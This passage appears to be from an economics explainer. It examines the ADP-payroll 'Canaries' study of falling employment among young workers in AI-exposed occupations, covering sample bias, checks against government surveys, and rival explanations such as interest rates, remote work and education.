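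The Canaries figures have neither adjustment. As of early December 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had not released the reweighted sample it promised. Reweighting by industry, state and size should be feasible, because ADP already does it for the NER. But the sample has very few of the smallest firms, and giving those few a large weight would make the results noisier.

The growth correction would be harder to adapt. The QCEW doesn't include ages or occupations, so ADP could correct overall employment growth at Ohio manufacturers but not growth in the number of 23-year-old accountants they employ. Applying the same percentage correction to everyone at those manufacturers would lower the exposed and less-exposed indexes together. The corrected sample could therefore have a much more realistic total and still have nearly the same kept-pace shortfall.

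### Too many factories, too few restaurants

Manufacturers hold 9 percent of ADP's payroll accounts but make up 3.5 percent of the establishments in the QCEW. ADP treats each account as roughly one work location, so both percentages are shares of workplaces, not workers. Larger employers and employers in the Northeast are also overrepresented among ADP's clients.

An uneven sample can still produce good estimates. Brynjolfsson points out that employers with fewer than 50 people make up less than 3 percent of the BLS survey sample, a far bigger skew than ADP's. But the BLS selects its employers to be statistically representative and weights their answers, and the Canaries researchers do neither.

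The skew toward manufacturing appears to be stronger in the Canaries sample. In the paper's breakdown of the records by sector, manufacturing has 23.3 percent, compared with about a tenth of private jobs nationally. Leisure and hospitality, which includes restaurants and hotels, has 3.9 percent, compared with about an eighth nationally. Construction has 2.6 percent, compared with 6.1 percent in the QCEW. Given these gaps, Brynjolfsson and colleagues are generous in calling the sample broadly representative by industry, though they note that it has too much manufacturing and wholesale trade and too little retail, accommodation and food service.

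Restaurants and shops, where many Americans in their early twenties work, are heavily underrepresented in the sample. The largest of the least exposed occupations in it include freight laborers, housekeepers, forklift drivers and packaging machine operators. The shortfall therefore compares young office workers with a less-exposed group weighted toward factories and warehouses. A representative sample would show a larger shortfall if restaurants have been adding young workers faster than factories have, and a smaller one if they have been adding them more slowly.

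The sample also has too many workers in AI-exposed occupations, compared with both the CPS and the ACS. This distorts totals more than it distorts the shortfall. Suppose the two most exposed quintiles had 45 percent of early-career workers nationally in November 2022, instead of the sample's 57 percent, and employment in each group changed by the same percentages as in the sample:

0.45 × (−11%) + 0.55 × (+10%) = +0.6%

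Early-career employment would then have grown slightly instead of falling by 2 percent, but the shortfall in exposed occupations would still be 19 percent. So the sample's figure for all young workers is a poor estimate of the national figure, even if the gap between the two groups is right.

### Freelancers, part-timers and small or public employers

Payroll records cover employees, so they exclude self-employed people and independent contractors. The QCEW excludes them too, so weighting the sample to match it would not correct the omission. If a marketing agency stops hiring junior designers and gives the work to freelancers of the same age, the records show a loss of young exposed workers and overstate the loss of work. The records also omit real losses among freelancers, such as a translator whom a publisher replaces with AI. Self-employment is less common in the early twenties than later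 in life, which limits both effects.

The paper's main sample excludes part-time workers. A graduate who can't find an office job and works 20 hours a week in a café therefore doesn't count as a less-exposed worker, which makes the shortfall smaller than it would be if every job counted. When an employer replaces full-time junior staff with part-time ones, those jobs drop out of the sample, which makes the shortfall larger. Neither effect seems to dominate, since adding part-time and temporary workers made little difference to the results.

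Very few firms in the sample have fewer than 10 employees. The researchers compare firm sizes with the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, an annual count that treats all of a company's locations as one firm. A 12-person branch of a national bank, which the QCEW would list as a small workplace, is therefore counted as part of a very large firm, and that describes it better for a study of who gets hired.

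Leaving out small practices and family businesses could bias the measured shortfall in either direction. A three-person accounting office that is slow to adopt AI may still be hiring its usual trainee, and omitting such offices makes the shortfall look too large. Omitting owners who use AI instead of hiring a first assistant makes it look too small, and a job that was never created doesn't appear in any employer's records.

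The balanced panel also has few government workers, with public administration making up only 1.5 percent of employment. The national shortfall would be smaller than the sample's if public agencies kept recruiting young analysts and clerks while companies cut back, and larger if agencies cut back more than companies did.

### Could start-ups be hiring the missing young workers?

New companies are the most important omission, because they could in principle explain the whole gap. If established firms hire fewer young software developers, other companies can recruit those developers more easily and perhaps more cheaply. The jobs would then have moved to employers outside the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call such reallocation a particular concern, and they note that applications to start new businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level. The unbalanced sample shows a similar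 divergence, but this doesn't rule out reallocation, because the only start-ups in that sample are those that choose ADP.

How many young people would start-ups have to employ? For every 1,000 early-career workers in each group in November 2022, the sampled firms now have 890 in exposed occupations and 1,100 in less-exposed ones. Suppose that new firms, all founded since then, employ another *e* young workers in exposed occupations and *l* in less-exposed ones, again for every 1,000 in that group at the sampled firms in 2022. The shortfall including new firms is

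1 − (890 + e) / (1,100 + l)

| Exposed workers at new firms (*e*) | Less-exposed workers at new firms (*l*) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19% |
| 50 | 100 | 22% |
| 50 | 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 50 | 14% |
| 260 | 50 | 0% |

To eliminate the gap, new firms would need to employ more than a quarter as many young exposed workers as the sampled firms had in 2022, while hiring few young people for other jobs. That seems unlikely for companies less than four years old. A partial effect is more plausible. Hiring 100 exposed and 50 less-exposed workers would reduce the shortfall to 14 percent.

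But new firms could also widen the gap. Many new businesses are restaurants, cleaning companies and building contractors, which mainly hire for less-exposed jobs. Start-ups backed by venture capital are the most likely to want young programmers, but they are a very small share of new businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Gupta and colleagues and by Kim and Koning, which suggest that start-ups built around AI have fewer employees than other start-ups and that those employees are more technical and more senior. Such start-ups would have few jobs for new graduates.

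The best evidence against full reallocation comes from government records that cover both new and old firms. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to follow workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12 percent, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Employment in less-exposed industries was stable. If start-ups in the exposed industries had hired everyone the older firms didn't, employment there would not have fallen like this.

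This doesn't rule out reallocation between industries. An accountant who joins a new construction company instead of a bank isn't counted in an exposed industry but still works in an exposed occupation. The ten quarters also end in mid-2025, a year before the latest payroll data in the Canaries paper. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that start-ups have absorbed all the missing young workers, but they could have absorbed some, and nobody has measured how many.

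### Education, job search and where people go

The payroll records in the Canaries data show that a person has a job, but they leave out much of what an analyst would like to know about young workers. For example, they don't show whether anyone uses AI at work or how a job's tasks have changed while its title stayed the same.

The data also omit workers' education. To test whether a bad market for graduates explains the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the share of workers in each occupation who had a college degree in the 2017 ACS. Every receptionist therefore gets the same value, whether or not they went to college. The researchers also can't tell whether the young people missing from accounting jobs studied accounting.

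*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau paper by Cody Orr, Lee Tucker and Lawrence Warren, measures graduates' exposure to AI by their college major rather than their job. It scores each major by the exposure of the occupations that its recent graduates entered before generative AI spread, so a computer science graduate who works in a coffee shop still counts as highly exposed. The paper finds that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most exposed majors. ADP's records can't provide this figure because graduates without jobs don't appear in payroll data.

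The records don't show who is looking for work either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the CPS to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate for recent graduates, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

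Fairlie and Wu's finding is evidence against a sudden rise in graduate unemployment, but it doesn't contradict the payroll figures. They looked for a change in the summer of 2026, while the gap in ADP's records has been growing since soon after ChatGPT's release, so earlier summers may already include part of any effect. The CPS also has few recent graduates, so a modest increase could go undetected, and graduates who take worse jobs don't count as unemployed.

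That last possibility would make the shortfall larger than the drop in exposed employment. Suppose a group of firms has 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in less-exposed ones. Over time, 50 people who would have taken exposed jobs take less-exposed jobs at the same firms, leaving 950 workers in the first group and 1,050 in the second. Nobody is out of work and exposed employment is down by 5 percent, but the kept-pace shortfall is 1 − 950/1,050, or 9.5 percent, because each of the 50 counts both as a loss in exposed jobs and as growth in the jobs used for comparison. The steady rate of switching between exposure quintiles doesn't rule this out, because people who never held an exposed job wouldn't be counted as switching out of one.

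Evidence on where graduates go is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* reports a move into lower-paying sectors, which suggests that some graduates are settling for less. *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, found no sign that young graduates are working in occupations outside their field. Both can be true, since an accountant who works for a retailer instead of an investment bank has changed sector but not occupation. If EIG is right, some of the young people missing from exposed jobs at ADP's long-standing clients may be doing the same kind of work for employers outside the sample. Others may have no job, and a study of the occupations of employed graduates would miss them too.

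## Checking the results against government data

Two government sources, the American Community Survey (ACS) and the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, can show whether young workers in exposed jobs are also falling behind at employers that don't use ADP. Both point in the same direction as ADP's records, but the gap is much smaller in the ACS, which the researchers could use only through 2024.

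### The same comparison in the American Community Survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed from 2022 to 2024 in ADP's records and in the ACS, then subtracted growth in the least exposed quintile from growth in the most exposed. They averaged ADP's monthly figures over each year because the ACS figures are annual. The difference was −0.132, or about −13 percentage points, in ADP's records and −0.022 in the ACS.

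The 95 percent confidence interval for the ACS figure runs from −0.055 to +0.011. It includes zero, so the ACS can't establish that there was any gap by 2024. It also lies well above the ADP figure of −0.132, so sampling error in the survey can't explain the difference. The ACS is large enough to detect a 13-point gap, which weakens a common defense of the ADP results, that other data are too noisy to show the gap. That defense does hold for the CPS, which includes only a few dozen young developers.

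Differences in who counts as a worker don't explain the gap either. The researchers removed the armed forces, unpaid family workers, the self-employed and finally part-time workers from the ACS sample to make it more like ADP's. The gap stayed between −0.019 and −0.024 throughout.

The comparison covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The gap in the ADP data has since grown to about −0.205, and researchers can't check that growth against the ACS until they have the individual answers from later waves.

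### Agreement in offices, disagreement in schools and hospitals

The researchers also split both sources into five broad sectors. The table shows each sector's share of employment at ages 22 to 25 in 2022, and the ACS figures are for full-time employees.

| Sector | Share, ACS | Share, ADP | Gap, ACS (95% interval) | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 21.5% | 34.0% | −0.213 (−0.353 to −0.072) | −0.231 |
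| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% | +0.057 (−0.023 to +0.136) | −0.037 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −0.049 (−0.142 to +0.043) | −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +0.245 (+0.104 to +0.386) | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −0.015 (−0.141 to +0.111) | −0.080 |

In professional, information and financial services, the ACS and ADP gaps are nearly the same. The ACS interval excludes zero but is wide, so such a close match is partly luck. The ACS estimate for the most exposed occupations alone is more precise. Young people's employment in those occupations fell by 8 percent in this sector in the ACS, with an interval from 4 to 12 percent, and by 6 percent in ADP's records. This is the best evidence from a national survey that the decline in young white-collar employment is not limited to ADP's clients.

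*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces most of the discrepancy between the two sources to education, health and public administration. In the ACS, young people's employment in this sector grew by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 12 percent in the least exposed. In ADP's records, it grew by 7 percent in the most exposed occupations and 15 percent in the least exposed. ADP's panel has few government workers, so its records for this sector probably come mainly from private hospitals, clinics and colleges, while the ACS also includes public schools and agencies. Young office workers may have done better at public employers than at private ones.

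ADP has too many young workers in professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a large negative gap, and too few in education, health and public administration, where the ACS gap is strongly positive. An obvious check is to keep ADP's sector gaps but weight them by the ACS shares:

- ADP gaps with ADP shares: 0.340 × (−0.231) + 0.229 × (−0.037) + 0.181 × (−0.109) + 0.155 × (−0.074) + 0.096 × (−0.080) = −0.126
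- ADP gaps with ACS shares: 0.215 × (−0.231) + 0.195 × (−0.037) + 0.208 × (−0.109) + 0.244 × (−0.074) + 0.137 × (−0.080) = −0.109

Correcting the industry mix this way closes less than 2 points of an 11-point difference. The calculation is rough because exposed and less-exposed workers are spread differently across sectors, so the sector gaps don't add up exactly to the total. (If they did, the first line would be −0.132.) Applying ADP's sector shares to the ACS gaps instead moves the result by about 4.5 points, from +0.013 to −0.032. Industry mix may matter somewhat more than the first check suggests, but most of the difference is within sectors. The lab has promised a reweighted sample for the dashboard. If it reweights by industry alone, the gap would probably still be much larger than in the ACS.

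### Growth in the least exposed jobs

A gap can widen because exposed jobs shrink or because less-exposed jobs grow, and the disagreement between ADP's records and the ACS comes from growth in the less-exposed jobs. In ADP's records, young people's employment in the least exposed quintile grew by between 11 and 17 percent in each of the five sectors, so its overall growth must also be in that range. In the ACS, it grew by 0.1 percent, with an interval of about 3 points on either side.

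In the most exposed quintile, the ACS shows a fall of 1.8 percent. ADP's figure for that quintile must be 13.2 points below its figure for the least exposed quintile, which puts it between a 2 percent fall and a 4 percent rise. So for the most exposed jobs, ADP's results were no worse than the ACS's between 2022 and 2024. The two sources differ almost entirely on the least exposed jobs, where ADP's clients added young workers but, according to the ACS, the country as a whole did not.

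The faster growth of ADP's clients would not distort the kept-pace shortfall if it raised both groups by a similar proportion, but the ACS suggests that it raised the least exposed group much more. If, for example, the June 2026 index for exposed jobs stayed at 0.89 but the index for less-exposed jobs were 1.00 instead of 1.10, the shortfall would be 11 percent instead of 19 percent. Nobody can calculate the true national figure yet, and the ACS may understate growth in the least exposed jobs.

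### The 2024 survey weights

Each ACS respondent has a weight, which is the number of people they represent. The Census Bureau sets these weights so that the totals match its separate population estimates. For the 2024 wave, it substantially revised those estimates, mainly because it had a better method for estimating net international migration. A change in weights can look like a change in employment. If 100 respondents in a job each represent 100 people in 2022, and another 100 each represent 95 people in 2024, estimated employment in that job falls by 5 percent even though the number of respondents is the same.

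The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages, averages and rates across these years instead of totals where possible. The ADP comparison depends on totals, because it measures growth in the number of people employed.

The revision also had the most effect on the weights of people who are not householders (a householder is the person in whose name the home is owned or rented). Many young adults who live with parents or roommates are in this group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it includes 73 percent of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62 percent of those in the most exposed. Average weights fell more for the least exposed workers, which would reduce their measured growth and make the gap look smaller.

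To see how much the weights matter, the researchers ignored them and compared the number of respondents in each year. The ACS gap widened from −0.022 to −0.047 for all young workers, and from −0.019 to −0.042 for full-time employees. It changed most in education, health and public administration, where it fell from +0.245 to +0.112. In professional, information and financial services it was −0.244, still close to the gap in ADP's data.

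The unweighted counts show that the ACS gap is sensitive to the weights. They are not a better estimate of employment, because the weights also correct for differences in how likely people are to be sampled and to respond. Even with the unweighted counts, 9 of the 11 points of difference from ADP remain. The national gap was probably about 2 to 5 points by 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

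### Tucker's study of employer records

*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, finds a much larger decline than the one in the ACS. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators come from wage records that employers must file with state agencies every quarter. The Census Bureau links these records across employers by Social Security number and adds workers' ages and other details from government files. According to Equitable Growth, a Washington research organization, the linked records arrive four to six months late.

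Because these records don't show occupation, Tucker measures exposure for each combination of industry and state, such as banking in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, hiring of workers aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. This drop was the main cause of the 12 percent fall in these workers' employment.

The hiring *rate* had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had fallen. Suppose an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 300 a year, a rate of 30 percent. If employment falls to 880 and hiring to 264, the rate is still 30 percent, although 36 fewer people get jobs each year. ADP's hiring rates also use headcount as the denominator, so they could recover even if entry-level hiring did not return to its earlier level.

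Tucker also found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in less exposed ones. The wage records include bonuses, which ADP's base-pay figures leave out, so the finding that pay has hardly adjusted may not hold once bonuses are counted.

The 12 percent decline is close to ADP's 15 percent shortfall as of July 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Tucker's comes from a regression, covers a narrower age range and treats everyone in an exposed industry alike, including a bank's janitors. Mixing in less-exposed jobs should make the decline look smaller than it would in a comparison by occupation. But Tucker found stable employment in less-exposed industries, which is closer to the ACS results than to the strong growth in ADP's records.

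Tucker's results and the ACS may be closer than 12 percent and 2 points suggest. A handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth in Tucker's data. If these are mostly the white-collar sectors where the ACS also shows a clear decline, both sources could be right. However, Tucker found that higher exposure went with fewer young hires in most sectors, which is harder to reconcile with the positive gap in education, health and public administration.

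The timing is also less clear than the headline result. When Tucker compares exposed industries with less-exposed ones quarter by quarter, hiring drops right after ChatGPT's release. A stricter test, called a triple difference, also compares young workers with older workers in the same industries, and it gives some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Part of the later decline could therefore continue an older trend. Two narrower measures, job gains among young workers and hires to replace people who left, still fall abruptly relative to older workers at ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks may account for up to a quarter of the relative employment decline through mid-2025.

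### Studies of the whole workforce

The best-known studies that find little effect from AI mostly cover workers of all ages. In work presented in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution studied how the labor market had changed since ChatGPT's release and found little evidence that AI had transformed the workforce. They also found that shifts between occupations were under way before ChatGPT came out, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*.

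This does not conflict with the ADP results. The Canaries paper also finds no widespread displacement, and the losses among young workers in exposed occupations are too small to stand out in a measure of the whole workforce.

A couple of months before the first Canaries paper, which he co-wrote, Chandar published a study based on the CPS that found no clear effect on employment in exposed jobs. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, the journalist Derek Thompson asked him why the newer paper was different, and Chandar pointed to the precision that comes from millions of payroll records. That is a good explanation for the difference from the CPS, but it doesn't account for the difference from the ACS.

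### Unemployment by exposure

Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag looked for AI's effects in the CPS by grouping workers into five levels of exposure to AI. In EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), they report that unemployment rose at every level, with a rise of 0.94 percentage points among the least exposed, and conclude that AI's effect on jobs is invisible by this measure. They also checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labor force instead.

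Three Stanford economists, including former BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer, extended the unemployment figures into 2026. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

These figures measure something different from the ADP gap. They cover all ages, and unemployment by occupation leaves out many of the people who would be most affected if firms hired fewer graduates. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a computer science graduate who last worked in a restaurant counts as a restaurant worker, and someone who has never had a job isn't counted at any level of exposure.

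*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a newer commentary from the Cleveland Fed, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. This conflicts with the EIG and SIEPR figures, though differences in exposure scores or starting dates may explain why. Kaymak's results support the ADP findings on one important point, which is that workers in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing or leaving jobs at a faster pace.

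### Young workers in the household survey

Studies that compare young workers' employment by occupations' exposure to AI come closest to repeating the ADP analysis. Economists at the Dallas Fed did this with the Current Population Survey (CPS), partly in response to the Canaries paper. They found that employment fell more in exposed occupations only among younger workers, with at most a slight effect on overall unemployment. This matches the age pattern in ADP's records, and the CPS data don't depend on which employers buy payroll services.

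The economists also found that the decline came mainly from fewer people moving straight into these jobs from outside the labor force, as students do when they graduate, according to the summary in the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed were not the main causes. The finding about the unemployed differs from Kaymak's result, but all three sources, including ADP's records, point to fewer people getting jobs rather than more people losing them.

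The Canadian bank RBC found a weaker pattern in the CPS. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* reports that the number of 22-to-27-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had held steady since October 2022, while the share of workers that age in those occupations fell by 5 percent. ADP's records also show a decline, but in the number itself, which fell by about 12 percent in the most exposed fifth. Some of the difference may come from RBC's wider age range, since the decline is smaller after age 25, and some from noise in the CPS. Still, a steady headcount conflicts with a 12 percent fall, which is another reason not to apply ADP's percentages to the whole country.

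In EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag ask instead whether graduates are doing worse than other young people. They argue that the unemployment rate is misleading here because more young people without degrees have stopped looking for work, so they no longer count as unemployed. They prefer to use the share of all 22-to-25-year-olds who have a job. That share has fallen for both groups, and slightly more for those without degrees. Leaving out people still in school makes little difference.

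If AI were mainly replacing graduates in entry-level office jobs, graduates should be doing clearly worse than less-educated young people. Ozimek and Goldschlag consider whether AI could also be replacing less-educated workers, but customer service representatives made up only 2.7 percent of employed young people in 2018–2021, and data entry workers 0.2 percent. They conclude that the main question is why young people of every education level are falling behind.

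Their study measures education, not AI exposure, so it can't refute a gap between occupations. A receptionist without a degree is in an exposed job, and a graduate who works as a nurse is in a less-exposed one. Graduates who can't find office work may also take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees, so both groups would be harmed. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives some evidence against this. It found that young graduates are less likely now than in 2017 to work in jobs that don't require a degree. The institute also concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for graduates.

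The other half of the ADP comparison is harder to reconcile with the government data. Young people's employment in the three least exposed quintiles grew by 10 percent at ADP's clients, and people without degrees do much of that work, yet the share of young people without degrees who have work fell. Growth in the young population could explain both, since the ADP figure is a count and the other is a rate. The faster growth of ADP's clients is a simpler explanation, and it fits the ACS.

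### The Federal Reserve staff review

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed much of this research in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as small and somewhat mixed, with evidence of some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to come later.

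Carollo and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the ADP results, since an effect on one small age group is small relative to the whole economy. But they based it on existing studies and did not test the data separately. They published the review on November 12, 2026, but finished most of the analysis in June, two months before the Canaries revision came out with data through June 2026.

Other reviewers reach different conclusions. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) concludes that generative AI has already reduced demand for workers in jobs where it can complete tasks more efficiently than people.

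## Whether the gap can be attributed to AI

Smith concludes that AI has already reduced demand for some workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't go that far in the Canaries paper. They call their results descriptive, because occupations with high AI exposure also differ from the rest in other ways. These occupations employ more graduates, allow more work from home, and did well during the pandemic while other jobs suffered. Any of these differences could have slowed the hiring of young people after 2022.

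To test rival explanations, the researchers run a regression on more than 600 occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. It relates the percentage change in each occupation's early-career employment from November 2022 to June 2026 to the occupation's exposure quintile. They then add other occupational characteristics to the regression. If remote work explained the gap, for example, exposed and less-exposed occupations with similar amounts of remote work should have grown at similar rates, and the estimate should shrink toward zero.

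The table gives the difference in growth between the most and least exposed quintiles, in percentage points. A dagger (†) marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Adjusted for | Panel starting in 2018 | Panel starting in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9† | −19.3† |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8† | −17.4† |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2† | −18.5† |
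| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3† | −17.1† |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote work in postings and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Education is the only control that makes much difference on its own. With all three controls in the longer panel, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both zero and the entire unadjusted gap. The data therefore can't establish whether the gap remains or disappears when all three explanations are accounted for at once.

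### Interest rates and the technology slump

The case for interest rates depends heavily on timing. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) found that job postings in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. A hiring freeze reduces headcount slowly, because employment falls only as people leave and are not replaced. The youngest age group shrinks first, because about a quarter of its members age out each year.

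Exposed occupations are also common in industries that may be especially sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed. AI also seems to have arrived too late to explain the first job losses. Almost half of the recorded decline in employment among young software developers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to outside developers only that March, and it didn't launch a version for large companies until August.

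Both authors work for Google, which sells AI, but their argument can be checked against public dates and commercially available data. Their evidence on seniority is weaker than it looks, because the result apparently depends on how one defines a junior job. Using seniority labels from the data company Lightcast, they found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, whereas one would expect junior postings to fall more if AI were replacing beginners. Other researchers used Lightcast's data on required years of experience and found that the share of postings open to people with three years or less had fallen more in exposed occupations.

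The test in the ADP data uses estimates by Gregor Zens and two colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to changes in monetary policy. Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested this test themselves. Adjusting for these estimates only narrows the gap in the longer panel from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, had already reported that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be *less* sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. When the researchers split occupations into halves with high and low sensitivity, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind in both.

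The unchanged estimate is weaker evidence against an interest-rate explanation than it appears. Zens and colleagues measured the effects of rate changes before 2020, which worked mainly through industries that produce goods. The 2022 increases may have affected software companies and banks in a way that earlier ones did not. Their estimates also use broad occupations and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. If these estimates miss what was unusual about 2022, adjusting for them would leave the gap unchanged whether or not interest rates contributed to it.

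*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used a different test and reached nearly the opposite result. The researchers used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of being on benefits in 22 broad occupation groups, by state and month. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others, but their advantage shrank as the Fed raised rates. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when the model left out interest rates, but that effect was no longer significant when the researchers let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate.

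The two events were so close together that such a model has little information to separate them. Unemployment claims also come mostly from people who have lost jobs, while the ADP gap comes from people who were never hired. The result is a good reason not to date AI's effects to November 2022, but it doesn't establish why hiring of young people fell.

The gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and started to fall, which is the main problem with the interest-rate explanation. Higher rates may well have caused part of the early decline, and Tucker's estimate of up to a quarter seems reasonable, but they are a poor explanation for the gap's growth in 2025 and 2026.

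Two other explanations for the gap apply mainly to technology companies. These companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Starting with the 2022 tax year, they also had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once. If either were the main cause, excluding technology companies should remove most of the gap, but it reduces the gap from 19.3 to 16.6 points in the panel starting in 2021. Excluding computer occupations at all companies makes almost no difference.

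### Remote work

Remote work may make beginners less attractive to hire because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly away from colleagues. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research in which sitting near co-workers increased the feedback engineers received by 18.3 percent. The jobs that moved home are also largely the jobs that AI can do. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

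Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. For remote work, construction carpenters and financial analysts are about that far apart. Taken separately, remote work and AI exposure each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. With both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

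Lambert and Schindler also compared firms with similar mixes of occupations. Those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023 to 2025. This is better evidence than an exposure score because it reflects what employers did, but the study had no comparable measure of which firms had adopted AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the regression by state and occupation with ADP's records and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires from 2019 to 2025 associated with one additional standard deviation of each kind of exposure.

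| ADP records, percentage points | AI exposure | Remote-work exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Each estimated separately | −1.06 | −0.32 |
| Both estimated together | −1.52 | +0.59 |

In their appendix, the researchers attribute the disagreement to the samples, but the studies also measure different outcomes. In ADP's records, "junior" refers to a worker's age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority label that Revelio Labs assigns to the job. A 35-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job is junior by Revelio's label but not by age. ADP's clients could also differ from the employers of people who maintain LinkedIn profiles. Nobody has yet run the regression on both data sets with the same definition.

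Another weakness of the ADP replication is that its result depends heavily on the base year. AI exposure already has a significant coefficient of −0.59 for 2018, which means that the junior share in exposed occupations rose relative to other occupations between 2018 and 2019. With 2018 as the base year instead of 2019, the joint AI effect by 2025 would be −0.93 instead of −1.52. That still favors AI over remote work, but the dependence on the base year makes the result less convincing.

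Other evidence from ADP suggests that remote work doesn't explain the whole gap. Among jobs that can't be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in those relatively exposed to AI, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, than in less-exposed ones. Adjusting for remote work reduces the main employment gap by less than 3 points in either panel.

The remote-work and AI explanations may also overlap. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in the newsletter Forked Lightning, that remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that software could then take over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. The remote employers that Lambert and Schindler studied may therefore have hired fewer juniors partly because they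 were using AI. If so, adjusting for remote work would remove some of AI's effect from the estimate.

### Education: a confounder or the channel

The adjustment for education compares occupations in which similar shares of workers had college degrees in 2017. It reduces the gap from about 18 points to 9 in the longer panel, where the adjusted estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the panel starting in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. AI can't have changed degree shares recorded five years before ChatGPT, so the disagreement is about what a high share of graduates represents.

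If employers have become less willing to hire recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because pandemic schooling left them less prepared, accounting firms would hire fewer young people while warehouses hired as before. Accounting's high AI exposure would then be a coincidence. Education would be a confounder, a separate cause correlated with exposure, and the smaller estimate would be closer to AI's effect.

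Now suppose that AI can replace the codified knowledge that new graduates bring to a job. Accounting firms would again hire fewer graduates, but because of AI. An occupation's share of graduates would then be another measure of its AI exposure. Comparing only occupations with similar shares would remove much of the effect the researchers want to measure, so the larger estimate would be better.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. That is reasonable with respect to education, but the range doesn't account for other explanations. If remote work and interest rates also contributed to the gap, AI's effect could be below the lower end.

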